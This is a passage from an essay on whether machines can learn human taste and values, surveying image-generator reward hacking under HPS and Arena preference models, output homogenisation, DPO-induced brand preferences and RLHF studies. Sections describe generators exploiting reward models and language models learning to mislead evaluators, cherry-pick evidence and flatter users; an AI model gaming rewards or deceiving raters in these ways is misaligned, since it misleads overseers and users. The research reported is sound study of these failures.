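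These tests therefore give some support to the pessimists' distinction between ordinary and reflective taste. Preference models have learned a good deal about what people pick on average, but they can fail to follow a person who explicitly asks for something unusual. Following such a request is simpler than predicting what she would come to admire after years of looking at pictures. Image generators trained against these models' scores can also come to favor what people pick on average.

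### A test of individual taste

A better test would measure whether a model can predict one person's considered judgments of work in a style new to the model. Each participant would compare many pictures, and the model would learn from those choices. Participants would then live with pictures in the new style for several weeks, perhaps read about them, and choose again. The style would have to be absent from the model's training data as well as from the participants' earlier comparisons, because a model trained on a century of praise for Cubism wouldn't be predicting how someone responds to something new.

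The model's score would mean little without a measure of how consistent she is. If she made the same comparisons twice, some weeks apart, and often changed her mind, no model could predict her choices perfectly. Suppose that on every pair she has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the picture she generally prefers, independently each time. She will then repeat her choice 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), but the best possible model, which always predicts the picture she generally prefers, will be right 90 per cent of the time. If her taste had changed between the two sessions, the calculation would have to separate that change from inconsistency.

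None of these studies has run a test like this. CreativePreferences mostly contains group decisions, the designers judged each set of designs only once, and the 2025 papers were new but not necessarily a new kind of science. If a model reached 88 per cent when the limit was 90, it would be hard to argue that machines learn only the average preference or only familiar styles. If it did well on familiar pictures but fell to 60 per cent on the new style, the models' success so far would look more like that of Sibley's shrewd observer, whose generalisations work until something changes.

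## Whether a learned model of taste survives optimisation

A preference model that predicts people's choices well may still be a bad thing to maximise, because selection and training both favour items that the model overrates. How bad it is depends mostly on the size of its worst errors, which tests of prediction hardly measure.

### The best of a thousand

Suppose that every picture has a true quality, meaning how much people would like it, and a score from the preference model. Measure both in standard deviations above or below the average picture, and suppose that they follow a bell curve together, with a correlation of 0.6. Then

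expected quality = 0.6 × score.

A model like this picks the better of two random pictures about 70 per cent of the time (1/2 + arcsin(0.6)/π). Real models do about as well. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four reward models with people's choices between images. One of them, HPS, from the same family as HPSv3, matched those choices 73 per cent of the time.

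If we keep the highest-scoring of 1,000 random pictures, its score will be about 3.2 on average, so its expected quality is 0.6 × 3.2, or about 1.9. The score overstates the picture's quality, but the picture is still better than about 97 per cent of pictures. Searching through more pictures continues to help. The best of a million scores about 4.9, which gives an expected quality of 2.9. So if the model's errors follow a bell curve, over-optimisation never happens, and even a mediocre model of taste is worth maximising.

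Picking the highest-scoring picture can fail when the model's errors have heavy tails, which means that very large errors are much more common than on a bell curve. On a bell curve, an error above six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one above three. If the chance of an error larger than *t* instead falls as 1/*t*³, it is only eight times rarer. Extremely high scores then come mostly from extremely large errors, because quality still follows a bell curve and superb pictures are much rarer. If the errors are independent of quality, the expected quality of the top-scoring picture eventually falls back towards that of a randomly chosen one as the search continues.

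The result can be worse if whatever misleads the model also spoils the picture. Suppose one picture in 1,000 has garish colours that give it a score of 10, but its true quality is −2. All other pictures follow the bell curve as before.

| Candidates | Expected quality of the top scorer, no garish pictures | With one garish picture in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
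| 10,000 | 2.3 | −2.0 |

An ordinary accuracy test would almost certainly miss the problem. Only about two random pairs in 1,000 include a garish picture, so the model's accuracy falls by less than 0.2 percentage points. The rarity of garish pictures also gives less protection when the model is used to train a generator than when it is used to select pictures, because a generator that earns a high score for garish colours will use them more often.

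### Training an image model on the score

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, against several rewards. These included an object detector that checks whether the things in the prompt appear in the picture, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether the picture matches the prompt, and HPS. They also trained it against HPS and the detector together.

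Training normally ran for about 3,000 steps, but when HPS was the only reward, the measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Before that, the generator's HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but it got worse at putting the right objects in the right places. Its colours became vivid and then unrealistically saturated. The generators trained on either of the other two rewards alone drew simpler scenes, with the requested object in the middle, and their aesthetic scores fell. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier progress, though the pictures were still too saturated.

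Training with every reward, including the combination, also produced pictures with artifacts, such as distorted tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training didn't remove them, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one with artifacts. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. A widely used aesthetic score did so 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. In one pair, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave 0.227 to the clean picture and 0.290 to the damaged one.

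These pairs are hand-picked, so they don't measure how well HPS predicts people's choices in general. But HPS predicts 73 per cent of ordinary choices correctly and 53 per cent of these. This is the kind of weakness that the garish pictures illustrate, and it matters mainly once a generator learns to produce such pictures.

The repair needed only about 200 example images, which Hong and colleagues used to improve the wording of a question for an existing vision-language model. They started with a plain question about whether the image had unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure rewrote it to mention irregular lighting and blending errors, and to include an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. The new reward is the probability that the model answers "no". It scored 80 per cent on the 202 pairs, although this may be too high if any of those pictures were also among the examples.

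Adding this reward to training helped, at least according to GPT-4o, which rated the results. The figures for the larger version of Janus-Pro, with 7 billion parameters, show what training on HPS had cost:

| | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Trained on HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Trained on HPS and the artifact reward | 0.661 | 0.582 |

On the smaller version, training on HPS alone improved both ratings. So optimising a flawed score can help before it does harm, or even while it does harm in other ways. A language model's ratings are an imperfect substitute for people's, since the model may miss some of the same faults that the rewards miss.

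Pessimists and optimists can both fairly cite this experiment. Pessimists can point out that the learned model of taste failed under fairly modest optimisation pressure, from a small generator with no awareness that it was exploiting anything. Using several rewards didn't prevent this, because they all failed to detect the same fault. Optimists can answer that people saw the extra limbs, described the fault in a sentence and corrected much of it with about 200 examples, whereas HPS had needed hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

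The optimist's reply depends on people being able to see the fault, and a malformed limb is easier to see than a flaw in a plan for an economy. It also depends on the repair lasting. The new reward still scored the damaged picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and a generator trained for longer could learn to produce the artifacts that the reward misses.

### Better preference models and more votes

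HPS may have failed because it wasn't accurate enough. Ba and colleagues argue that weak reward models are easier to exploit than strong ones. In their comparison, CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a text, predicted 60 per cent of people's choices, while the two best models predicted about 88 per cent. When they trained a generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps, its CLIP score rose by 7.3 per cent, but its score from the most accurate model fell by 4.4 per cent. If CLIP's errors simply followed a bell curve, that second score should have risen slightly.

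The method uses a language model to monitor training for the first signs of collapse, because training is hard to recover once the damage is obvious. When it finds them, it removes the weak reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with far more data in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Several of them work for Arena, which runs a website where people vote for one of two pictures made by different unnamed models. They trained a preference model on about 5 million of these votes, covering pictures from more than 100 generators, and then used it to train FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator.

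Even this model's score was unsafe to maximise by itself. The score kept rising during training, but the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse. Ban and colleagues saved the generator at five points in training and had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare each version's pictures with the original's. The best version won 50.7 per cent of the comparisons, so training had barely improved the pictures even at its peak. On a second generator, Ideogram-4, the best version won only 26.6 per cent.

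The cause was mainly that FLUX.2-dev's pictures left out more and more of what the prompts asked for, though they looked at least as good as before. A preference model combines everything into one number, so a gain in beauty can offset a missing object. If beauty is easier to improve than faithfulness to the prompt, training will keep increasing beauty even as more objects go missing. The bias towards conventional beauty that Guo and colleagues found in reward models would strengthen this effect.

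### Checklists and a veto

Ban and colleagues therefore combined the preference score with other rewards. A language model turned each of 10,000 prompts into a checklist averaging about 18 yes-or-no questions, and a second model answered the questions for every picture. The share of "yes" answers became a reward for following the prompt. Another checklist penalised unrequested additions, but only when the prompt was strict, because someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may welcome flowers beside it.

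With these rewards, FLUX.2-dev's win rate against the original rose to 64.2 per cent. The researchers then examined 205 of its failures and found that the model repeatedly added garbled text to pictures and drifted towards photorealism when the prompt had asked for another style, such as storybook illustration.

The researchers wrote a detector for each trick and used it as a veto. If a detector finds its trick in a picture, any positive preference score becomes zero. A flagged picture that scored 1.5 standard deviations above average gets 0, while one that scored −0.5 stays at −0.5. The generator gets no reward just for passing a detector. When the researchers did reward it for passing, its win rate was 52.6 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent when they used the veto.

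The veto didn't improve the overall result, which was 63.5 per cent with it and 64.2 per cent without it. The version with the veto was better at clean text and at following prompts, but worse at composition and style. Averaging the two versions' learned changes produced a generator that won 66 per cent of comparisons.

People also preferred the final version of FLUX.2-dev, which scored 1,202 in blind votes on Arena's website, compared with 1,133 for the original. On the usual Elo scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60 per cent of direct comparisons. This is the best evidence here for the optimists, because the generator was trained hard on a learned model of taste and people still preferred its images.

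The votes come from visitors to the same website that supplied the training data, so they can't reveal a mistake that those visitors share. Ban and colleagues also chose the best of the five saved versions, which makes sense for building a product but avoids the stretch of training in which the pictures may get worse. They ran each experiment only once. The final version still won only 30 per cent of the time on the prompts where both earlier versions had clearly lost to the original, and training damaged Ideogram-4's ability to draw text so much that they had to add a reward for spelling.

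More votes also helped. When Ban and colleagues trained the preference model on 10,000 votes and used it alongside the checklists, the generator won 53.7 per cent of comparisons. It won 60.7 per cent with 100,000 votes and 64.2 per cent with the full set. This supports Grace's expectation that more data brings a learned value closer to the real one. However, going from 100,000 votes to the full set took roughly 56 times as many votes and added 3.5 points. Even with the full set, the preference score wasn't safe to use without the checklists.

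### The most face-like image

Grace argued that face generators almost never leave out the nose, so machines might not omit whole parts of human value either. Soares replied that he would take notice when the image a model rated the most face-like of all looked human.

The obvious reply to Soares is that face generators draw samples rather than search for the most face-like image. They turn random noise into pictures that resemble the photographs they learned from. In some generators, setting the noise to zero gives something close to the most typical sample, and the result is an ordinary face. Soares's image would come from a search for the picture rated highest by a different kind of network, one that judges whether a picture shows a face. That search might well find something horrifying, but hardly anyone makes faces that way.

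Critics respond that the most typical example is rarely the best one. The most probable essay might be a single word, which wouldn't help someone who wants a really good essay. She needs a way to tell which essays are good that still works on essays written specifically to score well. An AI that chooses between plans needs the same kind of test, because a powerful one would compare an enormous number of plans and carry out the one with the highest score.

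Jenner and Treutlein (2022) make a similar objection in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They say the faces show that machines can produce more examples of something that already exists, but nobody has examples of superhuman performance for a machine to copy. The natural way to get beyond human performance is to optimise against a model that judges the results, and current judging models don't withstand that.

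They also explain which part of Grace's argument they accept. Suppose a learned score is never wrong by more than ε for any outcome. The highest-scoring outcome can be overrated by at most ε, and the best outcome can be underrated by at most ε, so choosing the highest-scoring outcome loses at most 2ε. If ε is 0.1 on a ten-point scale, the loss is at most 0.2. Slightly wrong values then do little harm, however hard the AI optimises.

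But the guarantee holds only if the *worst* error is limited. Jenner and Treutlein expect learned values to be nearly perfect in situations that people understand easily and completely wrong in some others, for example when a system has tampered with the sensors people rely on. The model is similarly wrong about the garish pictures in the earlier example. They barely change its average error, but the top-scoring picture among 10,000 is almost certain to be one of them.

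Some defenders of the comparison with faces propose a compromise, in which an AI could consider only realistic plans and favour the good ones. Many image generators work in a similar way, combining a model of what pictures normally look like with a push towards what the user asked for. One defender acknowledged that in existing planners of this kind, a stronger push gives plans that score higher but are less realistic.

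Critics object that staying close to the familiar works for faces because the training photographs include so many of them. One critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce nightmarish faces if it were optimised to satisfy a face detector. He thought that most good futures would look strange to us now, so a system that stayed close to its training data couldn't reach them.

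Engineers face a version of this choice when they train image generators. Ba and colleagues point out that some prompts can't earn as high a score as others, so training a generator to reach the same target on all of them may teach it to raise the score without making better pictures. They set a separate target for each prompt. The generator makes several pictures for the prompt, and training moves it towards those that no other picture beats on every reward. Human raters preferred the results nearly 80 per cent of the time. Because the generator has already made the target pictures, they are less likely to be absurd, but they are also no better than what it can already produce. For strong rewards, the method therefore keeps updating the targets as the generator improves.

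Judging by the bell-curve figures, stopping early might sacrifice little quality. The best of 1,000 pictures has about two-thirds of the quality of the best of a million, which is surely enough for a picture. The critics' case is strongest when more is needed, either because someone wants a plan better than any that people have made or because a competitor who searches a little harder will win. Sampling is a good answer to Soares about faces, but it works as an answer about powerful agents only if their developers can do without maximising.

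### A test with a frozen model

The dispute about optimisation is unusually easy to test. Researchers could freeze one preference model and train a generator against it in stages, each with perhaps ten times as much optimisation as the last. They would collect no new human ratings for training, write no vetoes after seeing the results, and keep every stage, not just the best one. At each stage, new volunteers would compare the pictures with those from earlier stages, without knowing which were which.

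The learned taste has survived if the score keeps rising and people like the later pictures at least as much as the earlier ones. Their preference may level off, because there is a limit to how good a picture can get. If people start to prefer the earlier pictures while the score is still rising, the model has been over-optimised, and the stage at which this happens shows how much optimisation it can withstand. The volunteers should also judge sets of pictures as well as single ones, because a generator that gives everyone the same attractive sunset might win each vote and still become tiresome.

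The Arena preference model, used alone, has already failed a small version of this test, although a language model did the judging. Combining it with checklists is a more interesting candidate, because language models wrote and marked the checklists without any new human votes. If people still preferred the pictures produced by training on this combination after 10 or 100 times as much training, with no further repairs, pessimists would have to explain why a learned score that withstands that much optimisation for pictures should fail for other values. If each stage instead produced a new trick that someone had to notice and write a detector for, the method's safety would depend on how well people caught the tricks.

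## Whether mistakes are seen in time

Some mistakes of taste show only when someone compares hundreds of items, or only long after the choice. The claim that mistakes of taste are easy to see rests on faults like a third arm in a picture of a man, which anyone notices at once. Some moral mistakes, such as a cruel remark, are also obvious at once.

### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing that some of the writers had help.

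Readers rated the stories by writers with access to five ideas 8.1 per cent higher for novelty than the unaided stories, and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness, which here meant suiting the audience and having the potential to become a publishable book. Readers also found these stories better written and more enjoyable. The writers who scored lowest on a test of creativity gained the most.

The stories written with access to ideas were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. Access to one idea raised this similarity by 10.7 per cent of the range found among unaided stories, and access to five raised it by 8.9 per cent.

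Readers therefore rated the more similar stories as more novel. Both findings can be true, because someone who reads six stories can tell whether one surprises her, but not whether fifty other writers have used the same twist. Recruiting more readers wouldn't reveal the problem unless each of them read many more stories. A preference model trained on their ratings would learn to favour the stories written with AI help, but it couldn't learn from those ratings that the stories were too alike.

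The increase was modest, and all the ideas came from one model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that using different models restores less variety than one might hope. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested, including 25 leading ones. They compared the answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

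In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from the Chinese Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. A user who asks for one motto can't see this similarity. The study behind these findings won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

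Reward models may contribute to this sameness. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers. They found that reward models followed the average human rating less closely where people disagreed or thought the answers about equally good. Suppose half of all readers prefer a wistful poem and half a funny one, but the reward model always scores the wistful one slightly higher. No single choice looks like a mistake, because half the readers would agree with it, but a generator trained on these scores could still stop writing funny poems.

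### How much sameness is too much

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is even when they can see all the answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than that, whoever wrote them. Jiang and colleagues themselves call the 0.11 figure a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

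Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found that 61 per cent of their pairs exceeded 0.8, even though they sampled answers in a way meant to increase variety. So the models' answers do cluster, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

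The critics also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent mentioned a river. This may not be a fault of the models, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. To find out, someone would have to know how often people make that comparison today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot study with human writers but didn't use the results, because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

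Suppose that people would choose a river 40 per cent of the time and a model does so 80 per cent of the time. Ten answers would often be enough to tell them apart, because the model would choose a river in at least eight of them about 68 per cent of the time, while people would do so only about 1 per cent of the time. But most users ask only once, and nobody knows how often people would choose a river. That rate will also become harder to measure if people increasingly write with AI, so the evidence needed to recognise this kind of error can disappear before anyone notices the error.

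Once someone has noticed the sameness, it may be fairly easy to reduce. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the requests, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective wordings cut the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. However, the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't test whether the metaphors were good.

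### A preference that is hardly in the data

Comparing outputs can reveal sameness, but it is harder to find out where a preference came from when the training data contain almost no trace of it. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 language models about 42 kinds of brand. The models named Nike most often as a running shoe brand, but when asked to recommend one and then say which they would pick, they most often answered Brooks. The pick differed from the named brand in 26 of the 42 categories, and the models tended to agree on the replacement. Firefox replaced Chrome, Signal replaced WhatsApp, and Singapore Airlines replaced Delta.

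Parikh looked for the source of this change in three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The models first learned to continue ordinary text and then to imitate good answers to questions. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Parikh gave each copy a short list that included both brands and measured how likely it was to choose the brand that the 102 models usually picked rather than the brand they usually named.

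Learning to imitate answers barely changed this probability, but DPO raised it by 11, 16 and 24 percentage points in the three models. Parikh searched 260,000 of the answer pairs used to train two of the models for requests for advice about these kinds of brand. In the pairs this search found, the better answer named the favoured brand only three times, and the worse answer named it once. The search could have missed indirect associations, but someone who checked the data for brand preferences would have found almost nothing to object to.

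The effect extends beyond brands. When Parikh asked one of the models to choose a sauce, its probability of saying pesto was 5 per cent after the initial training, 27 per cent after it had learned to imitate answers, and 67 per cent after DPO. He suspects that such preferences come from the AI models that judge which answers are better. Some evidence for this comes from the one model whose training pairs had a single judge, GPT-4o. DPO moved its choices towards the brands GPT-4o recommends by 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 14. But Parikh had to use the current GPT-4o for this comparison, not the version that judged the pairs.

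It isn't clear that any of this is a mistake, since Brooks may well be the better choice for a runner. The results about AI assistants are easier to call a bias. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude, Anthropic's own assistant, in 92 per cent of their answers, compared with 15 per cent for other companies' models. Someone who asks only once has little reason to suspect a bias, because "Claude" is a plausible answer.

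All three open models came from one lab and share much of their training method, so DPO may affect other labs' models differently. In the smallest OLMo model, the underlying probabilities changed during DPO, but the answers changed at a later stage of training. Parikh also asked only short questions with no personal context. Still, if training on general preferences can change a model's choice of sauce, it could also change its moral attitudes even if the training data included no moral examples, though Parikh didn't test this.

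### Choices that look equally good at the time

In all these cases, the evidence can be collected as soon as the models have answered, but for other choices it doesn't exist until later. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's taste as its ability to make good long-horizon decisions, meaning ones whose results appear only in later work. For example, a tidy program and a hasty one may pass the same tests today, and the tidy one's advantage appears when somebody has to change it. People use "taste" in this sense when they say that a scientist has good taste in problems. It is different from personal liking and from the ability Sibley described, such as seeing that a vase is delicate.

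To test this kind of taste, Pan and colleagues used decisions whose results were already known, taken from records of AI agents working on software and machine-learning research. Sometimes two attempts at a task proceed similarly until they diverge, after which one succeeds and the other fails. A single agent may also take a direction that fails, then recover by taking another. They cut the record just before the choice, which they call a decision fork, and asked a model which of the two directions was better.

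In one question, an agent is trying to repair a damaged language model. It can retrain the damaged part or try multiplying all the numbers in it by various amounts. Both options seem reasonable at the time. In the recorded attempts, retraining reduced the model's error score to 7.38, while the best multiplier left it at 10.15.

A language model proposed 4,657 forks. Pan and colleagues dropped many because they didn't show that the choice had caused the result. They also dropped questions that four other models could all answer from the wording alone, which left 729. They then showed the same four models the full record, including the outcome, and kept only the 502 questions on which all four agreed with the recorded answer. Two people reviewed 100 of these. After seeing the results, they reached a clear verdict in 172 of their 200 judgments, and 170 of those matched the recorded answer.

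A model had to answer correctly twice, with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 per cent. The models did much worse when the evidence came later:

| When the evidence for the better direction appears | Average score |
|---|---|
| A decisive fact is already in the record | 62.3% |
| Only after further work | 21.0% |

The score of 21 per cent is slightly worse than guessing. This may be partly because Pan and colleagues removed questions whose wording gave the answer away, which leaves a larger share whose wording is misleading. Raising two models' reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest made little difference. One model's score fell by 0.2 points and the other's rose by 2.2.

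Training did help. Pan and colleagues told one copy of the model Qwen3.6-27B which direction was better and had it write out its reasoning. They then trained another copy, which saw only the question, to reproduce that reasoning. The trained copy's score rose from 30.0 to 47.9 per cent on software tasks it hadn't trained on. An agent's success rate on 41 such tasks rose from 14.6 to 33.7 per cent when it used the trained copy's advice, compared with 39.0 per cent when all the advice was correct. The advice concerned decisions that had mattered in earlier attempts at the same tasks, so an adviser that had to identify such decisions itself would probably help less.

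A model learned to make better choices before their results were visible, by training on cases whose results had since become visible. This is good evidence that machines can learn kinds of quality that people don't see at a glance. A model could in principle learn about some long-horizon values in the same way, from old decisions about roads or schools.

But the software agents' results arrived within a single run, and a test could score them. A city may wait decades to see the results of a road plan, and its residents may still disagree about whether the plan was good. Even for technical work, Pan and colleagues discarded 227 of the last 729 questions (31 per cent) because the four models that saw the outcome didn't all agree with the recorded answer. The share would probably be higher for moral decisions, and the discarded cases would include many that people most want help with.

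### Wrong answers that look right

People can also miss an error already in front of them because they lack the time or knowledge to find it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reported that training on human approval made such errors harder to find. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In another, students had ten minutes to check a program the model had written.

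After RLHF, people approved the model's work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the experiment, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. Its programs could be wrong and still pass every test the students thought of.

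These figures are now much weaker evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit, which may explain many of the findings. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. Wen disagrees with them about how realistic the training was, according to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong post about the critique.

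Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in practice. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) separately reports that after RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 per cent. In a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims, and more often misled people with true statements. If these findings hold up, satisfaction ratings can rise while answers become less trustworthy.

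Flattery is harder to notice than an ugly picture but easier to notice than a subtly wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. It also describes research in which human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, so training on such preferences can reward an answer for being pleasing rather than good. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) warns that uncritical agreement could do harm in high-stakes settings by confirming an unsafe belief.

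Flattery is visible in the output, just as a bad picture is, and OpenAI could undo the update. But a user who asks whether to leave her job wants more than an answer she likes. If the model praises a bad plan, she may enjoy the praise, rate the answer highly and learn only months later that the plan was bad.

Language models have also supported both sides of a moral conflict, depending on whose account they were given. Suppose two sisters are quarrelling over who should look after their mother, and each asks a chatbot for advice. Both may end up believing that an impartial adviser agrees with them. Each reply may look reasonable by itself, and the error appears only when someone compares the two. The similarity between the stories was also visible only by comparison, so moral and aesthetic mistakes can both go unnoticed in this way.

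### Correcting for what evaluators believe

If mistaken approval comes from mistaken beliefs, modeling those beliefs might help. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, return to the simulated hand that hovered in front of an object and appeared to grasp it. The evaluator approved because she wanted the hand to grasp the object and mistakenly believed it had. A system that modeled this belief could infer that she values grasping, and reward actual grasping from then on.

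Lang and Forré describe each piece of behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. An evaluator attaches some value to each feature, but her rating depends on the features she *believes* are present:

rating = sum of (believed strength of each feature × its value)

true worth = sum of (actual strength of each feature × its value).

Suppose a rater gives a clip 10 points because she believes the hand grasped the ball. She gives another 4 points because she believes the hand grasped the ball and also knocked over a glass. Grasping the ball is then worth 10 to her, and knocking over the glass −6. If the hand in the first clip only hovered, that clip's true worth is 0. But if she never sees a clip in which she believes a glass fell, her ratings can't show how much she would mind. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about all the clips cover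 the combinations of features that can occur.

The work is purely theoretical and assumes that someone knows what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can model these beliefs precisely, or even list the features people use. They suggest using large pretrained AI models to build an approximate model, which might be enough if it could represent everything that matters to the evaluator. This model would need testing too, because a mistake about her beliefs would lead to a mistake about her values.

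The method could also help with taste. A reader who gives a story high marks for novelty may believe that few other stories resemble it. If a system had data showing that thousands do, it could correct her rating of that story while still recording that she likes novelty. It could likewise discount approval of a road plan from people who wrongly believed that it would shorten everyone's journey. But if they know what the plan will do and care too little about people without cars, the values the method learns from them will also give those people too little weight.

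### Measuring detection and delay

A viewer usually notices a third arm in an image within a second or two. In the 2026 incident involving a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, the access happened in June but was not discovered until August, and it became public in September.

Comparing those two cases exaggerates the difference between taste and other values, because one error shows in a single picture and the other didn't come to light for about two months. A fairer test would compare aesthetic and moral errors that become visible in the same way:

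| Where the error shows | Aesthetic error | Moral error |
|---|---|---|
| In one item | A man in a picture has three arms | A reply mocks someone's grief |
| Only across many items | Everyone who asks for a landscape gets the same sunset | Advice about a quarrel always favours whoever asks |
| Only later | A novel with a fine opening has a terrible ending | Kind advice gradually makes someone depend on the adviser |

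Researchers would mix known errors with sound items and give reviewers the same time and tools for both kinds. They would record what share of the errors the reviewers found, how long it took and how often they objected to sound items. They need the last figure because a reviewer who objects to everything finds every error. A separate panel, given the explanation, would have to agree beforehand that each error was real and that the paired errors were about equally subtle.

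If reviewers found the moral errors less often or later than the aesthetic errors in the same row, the critics would be right that moral mistakes are harder to see. If the rows differed much more than the columns, where the error shows would matter more than the kind of value. In that case, success with single pictures would be little evidence of whether people would notice all the pictures becoming alike. The optimists could also expect people to catch moral errors that show in a single reply about as well as they catch extra arms in a picture.

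Researchers could test the bottom row without waiting decades by using past decisions whose results are now known and cutting off the record before the choice, as Pan and colleagues did. They would have to choose cases that the reviewers hadn't heard of and that weren't in the training data of any AI model that helped the reviewers. Such a test couldn't include a moral mistake that everyone still makes.

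## Whether aesthetic and moral values are alike enough

If a machine can learn aesthetic values, that is a reason to expect it can learn moral ones, but only if the two are alike in the ways that affect learning. John Tasioulas, who directs the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, calls the line between ethical values and others, such as aesthetic ones, philosophically controversial.

### Good judges and missing rules

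In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume accepted that beauty is a matter of feeling but denied that everyone's feelings are equally good guides to it. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine. Both like it, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. For Hume, the standard of taste is what good judges agree on, and a good judge notices such details, has long practice, has compared many works and is free of prejudice.

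Some accounts of ethics have the same structure. Roderick Firth (1952) held that an act is right if an ideal observer, who knew all the facts and favoured nobody, would approve of it. John Rawls (1951) proposed that philosophers look for the principles that best explain the considered judgments of competent people. On these views, a machine that learns aesthetic or moral values must learn from good judges or correct for the faults of ordinary ones. Good judges are hard to identify. Finding the key in the cask proved Hume's tasters right, but nobody can expect a similar discovery to confirm a judgment about a sonnet or a broken promise.

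Moral verdicts may also lack rules, as Sibley thought aesthetic ones do. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues that a feature that counts in favour of one act can count for nothing in another, or even against it. For example, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but it no longer is if you discover that he stole it from a library. If Dancy is right, moral value shares the lack of rules that made taste look impossible to convey, which is the likeness the argument from taste needs.

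Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in 2000 that people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, which they couldn't do unless right acts had some pattern in common. But the pattern doesn't have to be short enough to write down. People do learn to make moral judgments, so whichever side is correct, the lack of a usable rule can't by itself make moral judgment unlearnable. A particularist would still warn that the next case may contain something, like the theft of the library book, that reverses the verdict and never appeared in the training examples.

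### What people expect of a moral judgment

People expect someone who condemns one liar and excuses another to point to a difference between them, but she can love one Monet and dislike another very similar one without explaining why. This expectation makes moral values easier to learn, because it produces the written reasons that language models learn from. It also turns one judgment into hundreds of examples, since if women have a right to equal pay, so does every other group. But people's stated reasons may not be their real ones, as the shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings showed. Giving different verdicts on two cases that don't differ in any relevant way is also an error in a moral model, though not in a model of taste.

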